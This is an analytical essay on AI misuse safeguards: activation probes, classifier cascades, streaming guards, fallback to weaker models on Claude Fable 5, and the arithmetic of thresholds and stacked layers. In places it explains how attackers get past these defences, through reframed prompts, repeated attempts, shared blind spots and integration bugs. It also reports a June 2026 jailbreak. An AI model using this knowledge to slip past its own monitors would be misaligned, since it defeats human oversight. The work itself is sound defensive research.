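Sharma and colleagues estimate how much computation the probe needs for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation, which comes to 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A small external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe needs so few only because the main model has already computed the activations to write its answer.

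The team tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers whose attempts were not in the training data. It was more accurate than the small model previously used as the cascade's first stage, and almost as accurate as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The probe worked better when it used all the model's layers than when it used only a few.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier gave the best result. The external classifiers' rankings of the attacks were closer to each other than to the probe's, even though all of them had learned from the same kind of data. Reading activations instead of text therefore seems to provide some of the independence a second safeguard needs.

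However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. This is a significant drawback in biology, where legitimate researchers send much of the traffic that looks suspicious, so it makes sense to use the probe for screening and get a second score before blocking anyone.

### The production system of January 2026

The final system does this. A probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score crosses a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

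z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the system blocks any answer with a final score above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25 and the answer continues. The classifier can therefore override a moderately confident probe, but only if it is more confident than the probe.

The team ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 5,500 and the complete system flagged about 50. The table compares the paper's four systems.

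| System | Computation, relative to the earlier pair | Flag rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers found serious weaknesses in this system at a lower rate than in the other three. It also used less than one-fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier and about one-eighth of that of the first cascade. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the safeguards would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

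The improvement in over-blocking is less clear. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries and calls it an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The paper defines the figure as the share of *all* queries refused, including any rightly refused. Compared with the rebuilt pair in the table, the drop is only about a third, and both intermediate systems flagged less than the final one. These small differences may partly reflect different models and periods, so I put little weight on the order of the last three rows, but the saving in computation is much too large to explain that way.

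The design also relies heavily on the probe. About 94.5% of exchanges pass on its score alone, so a harmful exchange that leaves little trace in the features the probe uses will never reach the Haiku classifier. Anthropic argues that attackers find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. This is plausible, but a probe responds only to patterns it learned from its training data.

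### Google's probes and very long prompts

Google has also put probes into public versions of Gemini, its main language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) presents the research behind them and deals mainly with detecting harmful requests in long inputs, a problem that doesn't show up in tests with short prompts. Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, enough for several complete code repositories, and a harmful request may take up only a few lines.

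A probe that averages over the whole prompt will nearly always miss it. If a 100-token request sits in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, and each of its tokens scores 10 points above the rest, the average rises by about 0.001. Taking the highest score instead creates the opposite problem, since one odd token among 900,000 can trigger a false positive. The team's preferred probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest of these averages. They trained it on short prompts only and tested it on long ones:

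| How the classifier combines evidence | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Exponential moving average, then the highest value | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest single tokens (worst version) | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Ten-token windows, then the highest value | 3.0% | 1.2% |
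| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

Kramár and colleagues combined the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a cascade with two thresholds. A prompt passes if it scores below the lower threshold and is flagged if it scores above the upper one. Only prompts that score in between go to the language model. Anthropic's system instead scores everything that looks suspicious a second time, including the cases in which the probe is most confident. Google's arrangement saves computation, but it has no second check to correct a confident false positive.

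When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone. The team also reports a cascade that beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the saving is fairly clear.

These probes read only what the user sends, so they cannot detect a harmful answer to a harmless-looking prompt. The preferred probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, about twice as many as Flash. The new designs did little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Kramár and colleagues present the designs as a way to get similar accuracy for less money, and the evidence supports this better than it would support a claim of greater security.

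### How much of an answer to read before judging it

Every output classifier in a streaming system must decide before the answer is complete, a difficulty the Gemini probes avoid. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two common faults of streaming guards to this early decision: they block sensitive but harmless text, and they fail to stop some jailbreaks.

Waiting for more text is one solution. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with 4 billion parameters that gives its verdict at the end of each sentence. A buffer holds each sentence until the guard has checked it. While the model writes the third sentence, the guard can check the second and the user can read the first, so the user mainly notices a short delay at the start. The guard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones at some point. That would be far too many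 for a public chatbot, though the tests contain many provocative prompts that are rare in ordinary traffic. A sentence-level guard has only a little more evidence than a token-level guard when it decides, and it also can't tell where a harmless beginning will lead.

Anthropic's weighting scheme works around labels that mark only whether the whole exchange is harmful. Labelling every token would remove the problem, but *NExT-Guard* (2026) points out that this is very expensive and that annotators have to make subjective choices, because a token's harmfulness depends on the text around it. NExT-Guard avoids new training. It finds features inside an existing guard that differ between safe and unsafe texts, then tracks them as the answer appears.

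This saving may come with many false alarms. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *PGuard* that NExT-Guard flagged 44% of harmless answers on average across two tests of over-blocking. They chose its thresholds themselves because no official settings were available, so better thresholds might have lowered this rate.

PGuard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses labels for segments of text, a compromise between labeling tokens and labeling whole exchanges. It reads activations from three layers of the main model and learns how much weight to give each layer at each token. The simplest version judges every token separately. Two others keep a running summary of earlier tokens, which helps when harm builds up over a passage. On Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with 122 billion parameters, the simplest version and one of the two that keep a summary reduced output speed by 0.82% to 2.26%.

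On general safety tests, PGuard's best average F1 across all the main models was 85.1% for prompts and 86.3% for answers, comparable to the scores of good external guards. Of the harmful answers it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. The prompt may account for much of this early detection, since the model's activations carry information from the question into the answer.

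Such averages can hide large differences between benchmarks, even within biology. Six versions of PGuard had F1 scores between 83% and 91% on the biology questions in SOSBench, but between 7% and 55% on those in WMDP, a benchmark of exam-style questions about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Several external guards did equally badly on the WMDP biology questions. So a guard that recognises openly harmful requests may have learned very little about specialist questions that sound academic.

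Lin and colleagues also tested adding an external guard that reasons about the cases PGuard flags. On a test of jailbreak prompts, the second guard raised precision from 95.2% to 98.3% by removing false positives. Recall stayed at 95.2% because the second guard could not recover anything PGuard had missed. The team suspects that deep role-play and fictional framing may leave too weak a signal in the activations, and they have not tested PGuard against people who adapt their attacks over several turns.

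### A probe with memory

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, took the use of local labels further. Their Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI published on 30 November 2026, monitors a model that carries out long computer tasks. A typical record of such a task is about 19,000 tokens long, and a harmful step may be surrounded by many ordinary ones. The team had a language model split each record into chunks, one for each request, action or explanation, and label each chunk separately, which produced more than a million labelled chunks for training.

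The probe has about 350,000 parameters. It updates a small internal state at every token, so the score for a command can depend on a request made thousands of tokens earlier. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless records in a validation set, it detected 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model from the Chinese company Moonshot, detected 72.7% of them from the text.

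The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because its training targeted this policy and this kind of record, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written prompt and one attempt per chunk. On short, isolated requests, the text-reading models did better when the testers allowed few false positives. They also flagged fewer ordinary coding sessions; Kimi K3 flagged 0.03% and the probe flagged 0.56%. Local labels made the probe better at locating harm, but one label per record worked better for deciding whether a record contained any harm.

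Alfano and colleagues measured the delay on real hardware, where a probe that needs few operations can still be slow. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced output by 4.8% when it shared a processor with the main model, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss in output to 0.6%, but required a fifth processor in addition to the four that ran the model. The team expects that a probe for biological weapons would need its own training data, policy and tests, so these results are only indirect evidence about biology.

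### When the main model changes

A company can keep an external classifier when it replaces the main model, because both the old and the new model produce text. A probe is harder to reuse because its weights fit the activations of one particular model. Lin and colleagues had to select layers and train PGuard again for every new model, even within the same family.

A company might skip this after a small update. Shire and Kim (2026) tested the effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set probes on public models to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the models with updated versions and left the probes and thresholds unchanged. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. In a second group of nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to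 15.12%.

This would not have shown up in a common quality check, which measures how reliably a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. The ranking barely changed in any of the 18 comparisons. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same while many harmless prompts move above the threshold.

The false positives are easy to fix. Shire and Kim ran a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and used the scores to choose a new threshold, which brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the first group. But a company also needs a stored set of harmful prompts to find out how many the probe still catches.

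## How refusals and classifiers work together

If an update to the main model makes a probe miss more harmful requests, the model itself may still refuse them. Companies rely on this kind of backup, which they call defence in depth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that no single safeguard is perfect, but together they make the model very difficult to misuse. The difficulty depends on what each layer does well and how often the layers fail on the same requests.

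### What each layer does better

A refusal comes from the main model, the most capable system involved. The model has to understand the conversation to reply, so it can consider what the student has already asked and what the lecture notes cover. It can also give a partial answer or ask what the student needs to know. Refusal training applies to every subject, while a classifier covers only the subjects in its policy.

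The same flexibility lets people persuade the model to comply with requests it should refuse. The model cannot check the context a user supplies, so a false story about who is asking may work as well as a true one. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven small open-weight models. Most of the models refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests but complied much more often when the prompt disguised or reframed the request. These results are provisional, because a language model graded the answers and nobody had yet validated its grades against human judgement. They are also weak evidence about the largest models.

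A classifier has one narrow task and does not converse with users, so they cannot bargain with it, though a prompt can still fool it. Exchange classifiers now read the answer together with the prompt, so the context they see is closer to what the main model sees. The remaining difference is mostly in understanding, since a small classifier may misread a conversation that the main model follows easily.

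When determined attackers ask about weapons, the classifier seems to provide most of the protection. In 2026, Sharma and colleagues compared a classifier system guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 with one guarding Claude Opus 4. They considered the comparison fair despite the different models because their earlier work had found that a system's resistance to attack depends mainly on the strength of its classifier. Outside the few areas that classifiers cover, the model's own refusals matter much more.

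Classifiers are also quicker to repair. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government restricted access to the model. Less than three weeks after the restriction, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure applies only to that technique, and the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A fast repair can easily be too broad because the developers have little time to teach the classifier which similar requests are harmless.

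### Which layer stopped the request

A refusal is usually an ordinary reply in which the model writes that it won't help, and it may include a reason or a safer suggestion. A moderation classifier does not write to the user, so signs of a block appear outside the answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the Claude apps show a notice when a block causes a switch to another model, and they label the new answer with the name of the model that wrote it. An output classifier can also cut off an answer mid-sentence, although a lost connection looks much the same.

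Developers get more information from the category field that accompanies a block. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) listed three categories at the model's launch, and the Anthropic documentation now lists five: cyber harm, biological harm, work on competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general category for other harms. If the field is empty, the developer knows that the request was blocked but not which policy was involved. Inspect, the testing software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records an unresolved classifier block as "content_filter", so researchers can count these blocks separately from answers in which the model declines.

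The distinction affects what an honest user should do next. After a refusal, the student can explain the assignment, and the model may reconsider. If a classifier blocked the exchange, resending the same message will usually fail because the flagged text is still in the conversation.

### What a company can do with a flag

The simplest response to a classifier flag is to stop the answer. If this happens partway through, Anthropic advises developers to discard the incomplete text already shown.

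A company can instead pass the blocked request to a weaker model. If a developer has set up this fallback and the answer is streaming, the second model continues from the text on the screen. It receives that text but not the first model's private reasoning or any unfinished instructions to outside software. If the answer is not streaming, the second model starts over. Only a classifier block triggers fallback. If the first model is overloaded, the developer gets an ordinary error, and if the second model is overloaded, the original block stands.

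The response to a flagged request can vary by subject. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities to a weaker model, as it did with biology requests. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are now blocked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same block on the weaker Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so switching to those models doesn't avoid it.

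Users may also have to pay for a blocked request. In June 2026, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model had written anything. By September it was charging for them in biology, AI development and reasoning extraction, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic says these categories have its lowest false-positive rates. The charge makes it more expensive to send thousands of prompts to find out what gets through, but a biologist whose harmless question is blocked also has to pay.

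Finally, a company can record a flag and review it later, whether or not it blocks the request. The records that Anthropic keeps for Fable 5 also help it find harmless requests that its classifiers blocked. Anthropic logs each time a person views these records and almost always deletes them after 30 days.

### Fallback on Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 is the clearest example of fallback because Anthropic built the model's launch around fallback. From 9 June 2026, requests that its classifiers flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying went to Claude Opus 4.8, which was then the company's next most capable model. Anthropic reported that fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

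That average covers all users, including the many who never asked about biology or computer security. In June, nearly every relevant question from a biologist went to Opus. The figure was also early company data, and it counts sessions, so it doesn't show how many individual requests were affected.

Anthropic's main reason for fallback was that an answer from Opus is "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable". Fallback also makes a broad classifier easier to tolerate. Without it, a false positive leaves a student who asks about vaccines with no answer, which gives the company a strong reason to raise the threshold. With fallback, the student still gets a good explanation from Opus and loses only the difference in quality between the two models, so the company can flag more requests.

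This let Anthropic release Fable 5 before it had a precise biology classifier. The company told Fortune (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026) that some harmless requests might be blocked at first, but that it wanted to make the model generally available, safely, as soon as it could. Anthropic said that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), arguing that the realistic alternative was using Opus all the time, so using it 5% of the time is a fairly small loss.

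Fallback is safe only if the second model cannot give the dangerous help the first one could, or has safeguards that stop it. Opus has its own classifiers and refusals, so a request that Fable's classifiers flag may be blocked a second time. As its models have improved, Anthropic has switched the fallback for flagged biology requests to Opus 5, which it says lacks Fable's level of biological capability. Flagged requests about offensive hacking still go to the older Opus 4.8. Each time the company upgrades the fallback model, it has to check that the new model does not provide the help the classifier was meant to withhold.

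### The complaint about clarity

An outright block has an advantage over fallback because nobody can mistake it for the stronger model's best answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus. Even professional testers could not easily tell which model was answering. A tester can count a blocked question as unanswered, but a score that mixes answers from two models is hard to interpret.

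Developers can find out which model answered, but the information is easy to overlook. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's system can send later messages straight to the fallback model. Those answers contain no marker of a switch because none occurred during them, so the developer has to check the usage record, which lists the models that ran. Fallback is off by default on the API, so developers get a plain block unless they turn fallback on. Users of the Claude apps can turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation.

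Critics objected more strongly to a restriction that users could not see. At launch, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective at developing large language models, without telling the user. Its methods included altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations and making small changes to its weights. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) complained that a developer who got bad advice could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had taken effect. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted the visible fallback for biology and cybersecurity as consistent, if frustrating, and asked why AI research did not get a classifier too. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic replaced the hidden restriction with a classifier and a visible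 fallback.

Secrecy had a security purpose. Mowshowitz points out that a visible switch lets attackers see what the classifier flags, and that the company may then have to block a much wider range of requests to compensate. He still thinks the hidden switch was worse, because many people who never triggered it would worry that they had. He thinks even ten times as many visible switches would do less damage. An outright block reveals as much to an attacker as a visible switch, so the security argument doesn't favour either of those two.

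### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose that a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests and that the main model fails to refuse 10% of them. These numbers are illustrative. A harmful request succeeds only if both layers miss it, and if their errors are independent, the chance of that is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%

If the errors are correlated, the chance is higher. For two layers with miss rates p and q and a correlation ρ between their misses, it is

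P(both miss) = p · q + ρ · √(p(1 − p) · q(1 − q))

With ρ = 0.3, this gives

0.005 + 0.3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5%

A correlation of 0.3 makes the combined miss rate about five times as high as it would be with no correlation. In the worst case, the model fails to refuse every request that the classifier misses, so the combined rate is 5% and the refusals add nothing. The correlation in that case is about 0.69, and it cannot reach 1 because the model misses twice as many requests as the classifier does.

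| How the misses overlap | Correlation | Both layers miss | Classifier misses that the model still refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| Partly shared | 0.3 | 2.5% | About half |
| Every classifier miss is also a model miss | 0.69 | 5% | None |

The multiplication also assumes that either layer can stop a request alone. This is true of a refusal and a classifier, but not of the two stages of a cascade, where both have to flag an exchange before the system blocks it. If the two stages had the same miss rates and their errors were independent, the cascade would miss 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%, of harmful requests.

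Layers that can each block a request alone produce more false positives than layers that must agree. If two layers each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, about 2% of harmless requests are blocked when either layer can act alone and 0.01% when both must agree. Developers use cascades to save computation and avoid false positives, and they add separate layers to reduce misses. Anthropic does both, so a harmful request has to get past the classifier cascade and then the model's own refusal.

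### Why an attacker breaks the independence assumption

A miss rate is an average over a set of requests. Two layers can make independent errors on one set and closely matched errors on another, so whether their errors are independent depends partly on the requests. A developer might test both layers on a fixed set of prompts and find that they rarely fail together. But an attacker searches for the few prompts on which both fail, rather than drawing prompts at random from the developer's set.

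Repeated attempts raise the chance of getting past the safeguards, even without any skill. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, a person needs about 140 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 2.5%, 28 attempts are enough. A person who learns from each failure would probably need fewer. Account bans and log review help by limiting the number of attempts.

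Refusals and classifiers share some blind spots even before an attacker looks for them. The same company usually writes the policy for both layers, so a danger that the policy omits may be missing from both sets of training data. Both layers also read the same text, so neither can tell a harmful question from a legitimate one with identical wording, and a third system reading the same words would not help much. Identity checks can help because they add information that the conversation does not contain.

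Developers can reduce the overlap by making the layers work differently. The best evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found that an activation probe and an external classifier ranked stored attacks less similarly than two external classifiers did. Because of this difference, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier reduced successful attacks substantially, whereas combining the two external classifiers reduced them only modestly.

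The team chose the best weights for each combination on the same attacks they used to score it, which would slightly inflate the results. This probably explains little of the gain, since equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. A more important limit is that the attacks had already been collected, and nobody was adapting them to defeat the combination. The comparison also covers only classifiers, not refusals. A probe reads the internal activations of the same model that produces the refusals, so a prompt that keeps the model from recognising harm could weaken both. Probes and refusals may therefore be less independent of each other than probes and external classifiers are.

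All the layers also depend on the software that connects them. During development and testing, Sharma and colleagues found that bugs in this software could act as jailbreaks, because even a perfect classifier is useless if the system doesn't use its output. One such bug can disable several safeguards at once, and testing each classifier separately will not find it. The team therefore recommends testing the system end to end.

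Researchers have defeated stacked safeguards, including one of Anthropic's own two-stage classifier systems, though this took expert testers substantial effort and automated tools.

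## Thresholds, false alarms and what passes without a flag

An attacker who gets past every safeguard sees an ordinary answer, with no notice and no field recording a block. In those respects, the exchange looks the same as a student's question about vaccines.

### Three ways to pass

A classifier lets an answer through when the answer's score stays below the threshold. Usually the answer is harmless and the classifier scored it correctly. Sometimes the answer is plainly harmful and the classifier missed it, perhaps because the model was too small to interpret the science correctly. And sometimes the user has disguised the prompt or the answer, so the score reflects the disguise. The company's logs contain a low score in all three cases, so the absence of a flag doesn't show that an answer is safe. A flag is equally limited evidence of bad intent, because a scientist's routine work can include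 text that scores high.

A company's rules determine what counts as a classifier error. Anthropic counts a false negative when a classifier misses content that its rules cover, and a false positive when the classifier flags content outside them. A chemical weapons classifier therefore makes no error when it passes instructions for a fake ID. Blocking a vaccine researcher's harmless virology question isn't a false positive for the biology classifier either, because Anthropic blocks dual-use research on purpose. A company that reports fewer false positives may not have counted blocks like this one.

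### Rates and rare events

Two rates describe how a classifier performs at a given threshold:

true positive rate = harmful exchanges flagged / all harmful exchanges

false positive rate = harmless exchanges flagged / all harmless exchanges

The true positive rate is also called recall. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on recall, the false positive rate and how rare harmful content is.

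Suppose a company handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95 of them. These numbers are invented. For the false positive rate, take 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's production system flagged in December 2025. (That share includes correct flags, but in this example they are too few to matter.)

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
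| Flagged | 95 | 5,000 | 5,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,994,900 | 9,994,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The precision is 95 / 5,095, or about 1.9%. If the false positive rate were 0.38%, the increase in refusals that Anthropic measured for its first constitutional classifiers, there would be about 38,000 false alarms and the precision would fall to about 0.25%, or one correct flag in 400.

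Catching more of the harmful exchanges would barely raise precision. A classifier that caught all 100 would still have a precision of only 2%, because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.05% to about 0.001%, or roughly one harmless exchange in 105,000.

False alarms also take time to review. If a person spent two minutes on each flag, 5,000 false alarms would take about 170 hours and 38,000 would take nearly 1,300. This is one reason to let software do the first review and pass only some cases to people.

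The least certain number in the example is the 100 harmful exchanges. If there were 1,000 and the two rates stayed the same, precision would be about 16%. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This is evidence that dangerous users exist, but it doesn't show how much of a chatbot's traffic comes from them. Without knowing what share of exchanges are harmful, nobody outside the company can calculate the precision of its classifiers, even if it publishes both rates.

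### What a flag is evidence of

Even a flag with a precision of 2% is strong evidence in one sense. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a flag on the odds that an exchange is harmful:

odds after a flag = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

In the first example, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.0005, or 1,900. The flag multiplies the odds of harm by this ratio. The odds start at about 1 to 100,000 and end at about 1 to 53, so the flagged exchange is still almost certainly harmless.

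For an exchange that passes, the ratio is (1 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.05. The odds of harm fall by a factor of twenty, to about 1 in 2 million. They are this low mostly because harm was rare to begin with. The twentyfold drop depends on the classifier catching 95% of harmful exchanges of the kind in question. If an attacker has found a jailbreak that the classifier catches only 5% of the time, the ratio is about 0.95 and a pass is almost no evidence of safety.

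The false positive rate also varies between groups of users. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of harmful virology requests and 70% of harmless ones. A flag on a virologist's request then multiplies the odds that it is harmful by only about 1.4. If the classifier flags every virology request, a flag leaves those odds unchanged and shows only that the request is about virology.

Repeated flags can mislead in the same way, because false alarms on the same account are not independent. If they were, a second flag would multiply the odds by 1,900 again, and two or three flags would be enough to identify an attacker. But a virologist asks about viruses every day, so ten flags may reflect only the person's job. A company that suspended accounts after a fixed number of flags would suspend many virologists.

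Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, was among the people who reported fallbacks soon after Claude Fable 5 launched, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*.

### Why a company blocks requests it believes are harmless

Most flags are probably false alarms already, but Anthropic deliberately adds more so that fewer harmful requests slip through. It sets its classifiers to pass only requests that look very clearly safe. The probably harmless content that this blocks is called a safety margin.

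This can be reasonable when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful request through and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H)

If H is 10,000 times C, the company should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful, even one that is 99.9% likely to be harmless.

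The same reasoning applies to changing the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold raises the number of harmful exchanges caught from 95 to 99, and the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.38%. The company stops four more harmful exchanges and blocks about 33,000 more harmless ones, or about 8,250 for each additional harmful one it stops. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is 1,000 times as bad.

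People who disagree about over-blocking often disagree about H and C. A biological attack could be catastrophic, which makes H large. But companies expect an attacker to need many answers over weeks, so one missed exchange would rarely be decisive, and later review of the logs might still catch the user. C is small for a student who gets a slightly worse explanation from a fallback model, and much larger for a scientist whose work depends on the stronger model.

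False alarms deprive researchers of more help as models improve. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes tests in which Claude Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to bind to 12 chosen targets, a first step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10% to 15% typical in the field. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, but a researcher who asks it for molecular design gets an answer from a weaker model.

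A margin also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour, and if that behaviour lies inside the margin, it is probably harmless. Anthropic distinguishes these jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones.

Anthropic puts the technique that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026 in the minor group, citing its finding that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. This is fairly good evidence, partly because outsiders with access to those models could repeat the test. Without such a test, the label would mean less, because Anthropic would be judging whether a jailbreak had stayed within a margin it had set itself. A similar test in biology would be harder to publish, since the comparison might contain dangerous answers.

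### How Fable 5 came to block almost all biology

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the safety margin in biology was wide enough to cover nearly the whole subject. In the launch announcement, Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and said it expected them to frustrate some users.

How strict the safeguards seemed depended on what people counted. Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives two results from outside testers. Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, while Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity. The figures are compatible because most sessions have nothing to do with biology.

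*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test from June, found that the classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 virology questions. It blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and Opus 4.8 answered every question in the test. Fifteen questions per subject is too few to conclude, as the write-up does, that the classifier blocks school biology more often than virology. But 15 blocks out of 15 would be unlikely if the true block rate for such school biology questions were below about 80%.

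Users quickly noticed the over-blocking. Constantin (2026), in *'Access versus catastrophe': Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*, wrote that it had become a running joke, and quoted one observer's quip that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Others complained that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. The June test suggests how this could happen. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the tester's blocked questions produced an error instead of an answer from another model. When one AI agent hands parts of a job to others, one such error can halt the whole job, so a data analyst might lose an afternoon's work because one file mentioned a gene.

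### The August correction

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier constitution, which now describes harmless uses of biology in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the new rules. Anthropic then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its testing. People could now expect Fable 5 itself to explain their lab results or symptoms, help with coursework and support doctors and nurses with more clinical tasks.

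Total fallbacks fell by less, because the update did not affect fallbacks in other areas, such as cybersecurity. The size of the drop in each product depends on how many of its fallbacks came from biology:

drop in total fallbacks = 0.85 × biology's share of fallbacks before the update

To take an invented example, if biology had caused half of the fallbacks in a chat app and a tenth of those in a coding tool, total fallbacks would have fallen by about 43% in the app and 9% in the tool. In that case, a programmer might hardly have noticed a change that made a large difference to a medical student. The bigger improvement for programmers came in September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, partly because it had decided to let the model look for software vulnerabilities.

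Anthropic has described the 85% drop in two ways. In August, it said that all biology-related fallbacks across its products had fallen by that much. In September, it said that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions have different implications for who had been affected. If all biology fallbacks fell by 85%, the research questions that Anthropic still blocks made up at most about 15% of the original total, so the launch classifier was mostly redirecting students, patients and other people with everyday questions. If the figure covers only elementary questions, researchers could have been a much larger share of the people redirected.

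Little changed for researchers, because the classifier still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. This excludes a lot of useful work in toxicology. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A chemist doing similar work today would ask many questions about how a poison acts on the body.

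Fable 5.1 launched in September with the same biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) still lists strong biology safeguards as one reason the company can offer Fable to everyone.

### The missing error rate

Anthropic said in its August announcement that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but did not report how often it misses such content.

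This makes the 85% drop in fallbacks hard to interpret, because a company can reduce false alarms either by training a more accurate classifier or by letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic attributes the August improvement to greater accuracy. The drop alone doesn't rule out more misses, but Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Its earlier research found that detailed lists of harmless topics made classifiers better at stopping attacks, and much of what the new rules allow, such as help with lab results, has little to do with weapons.

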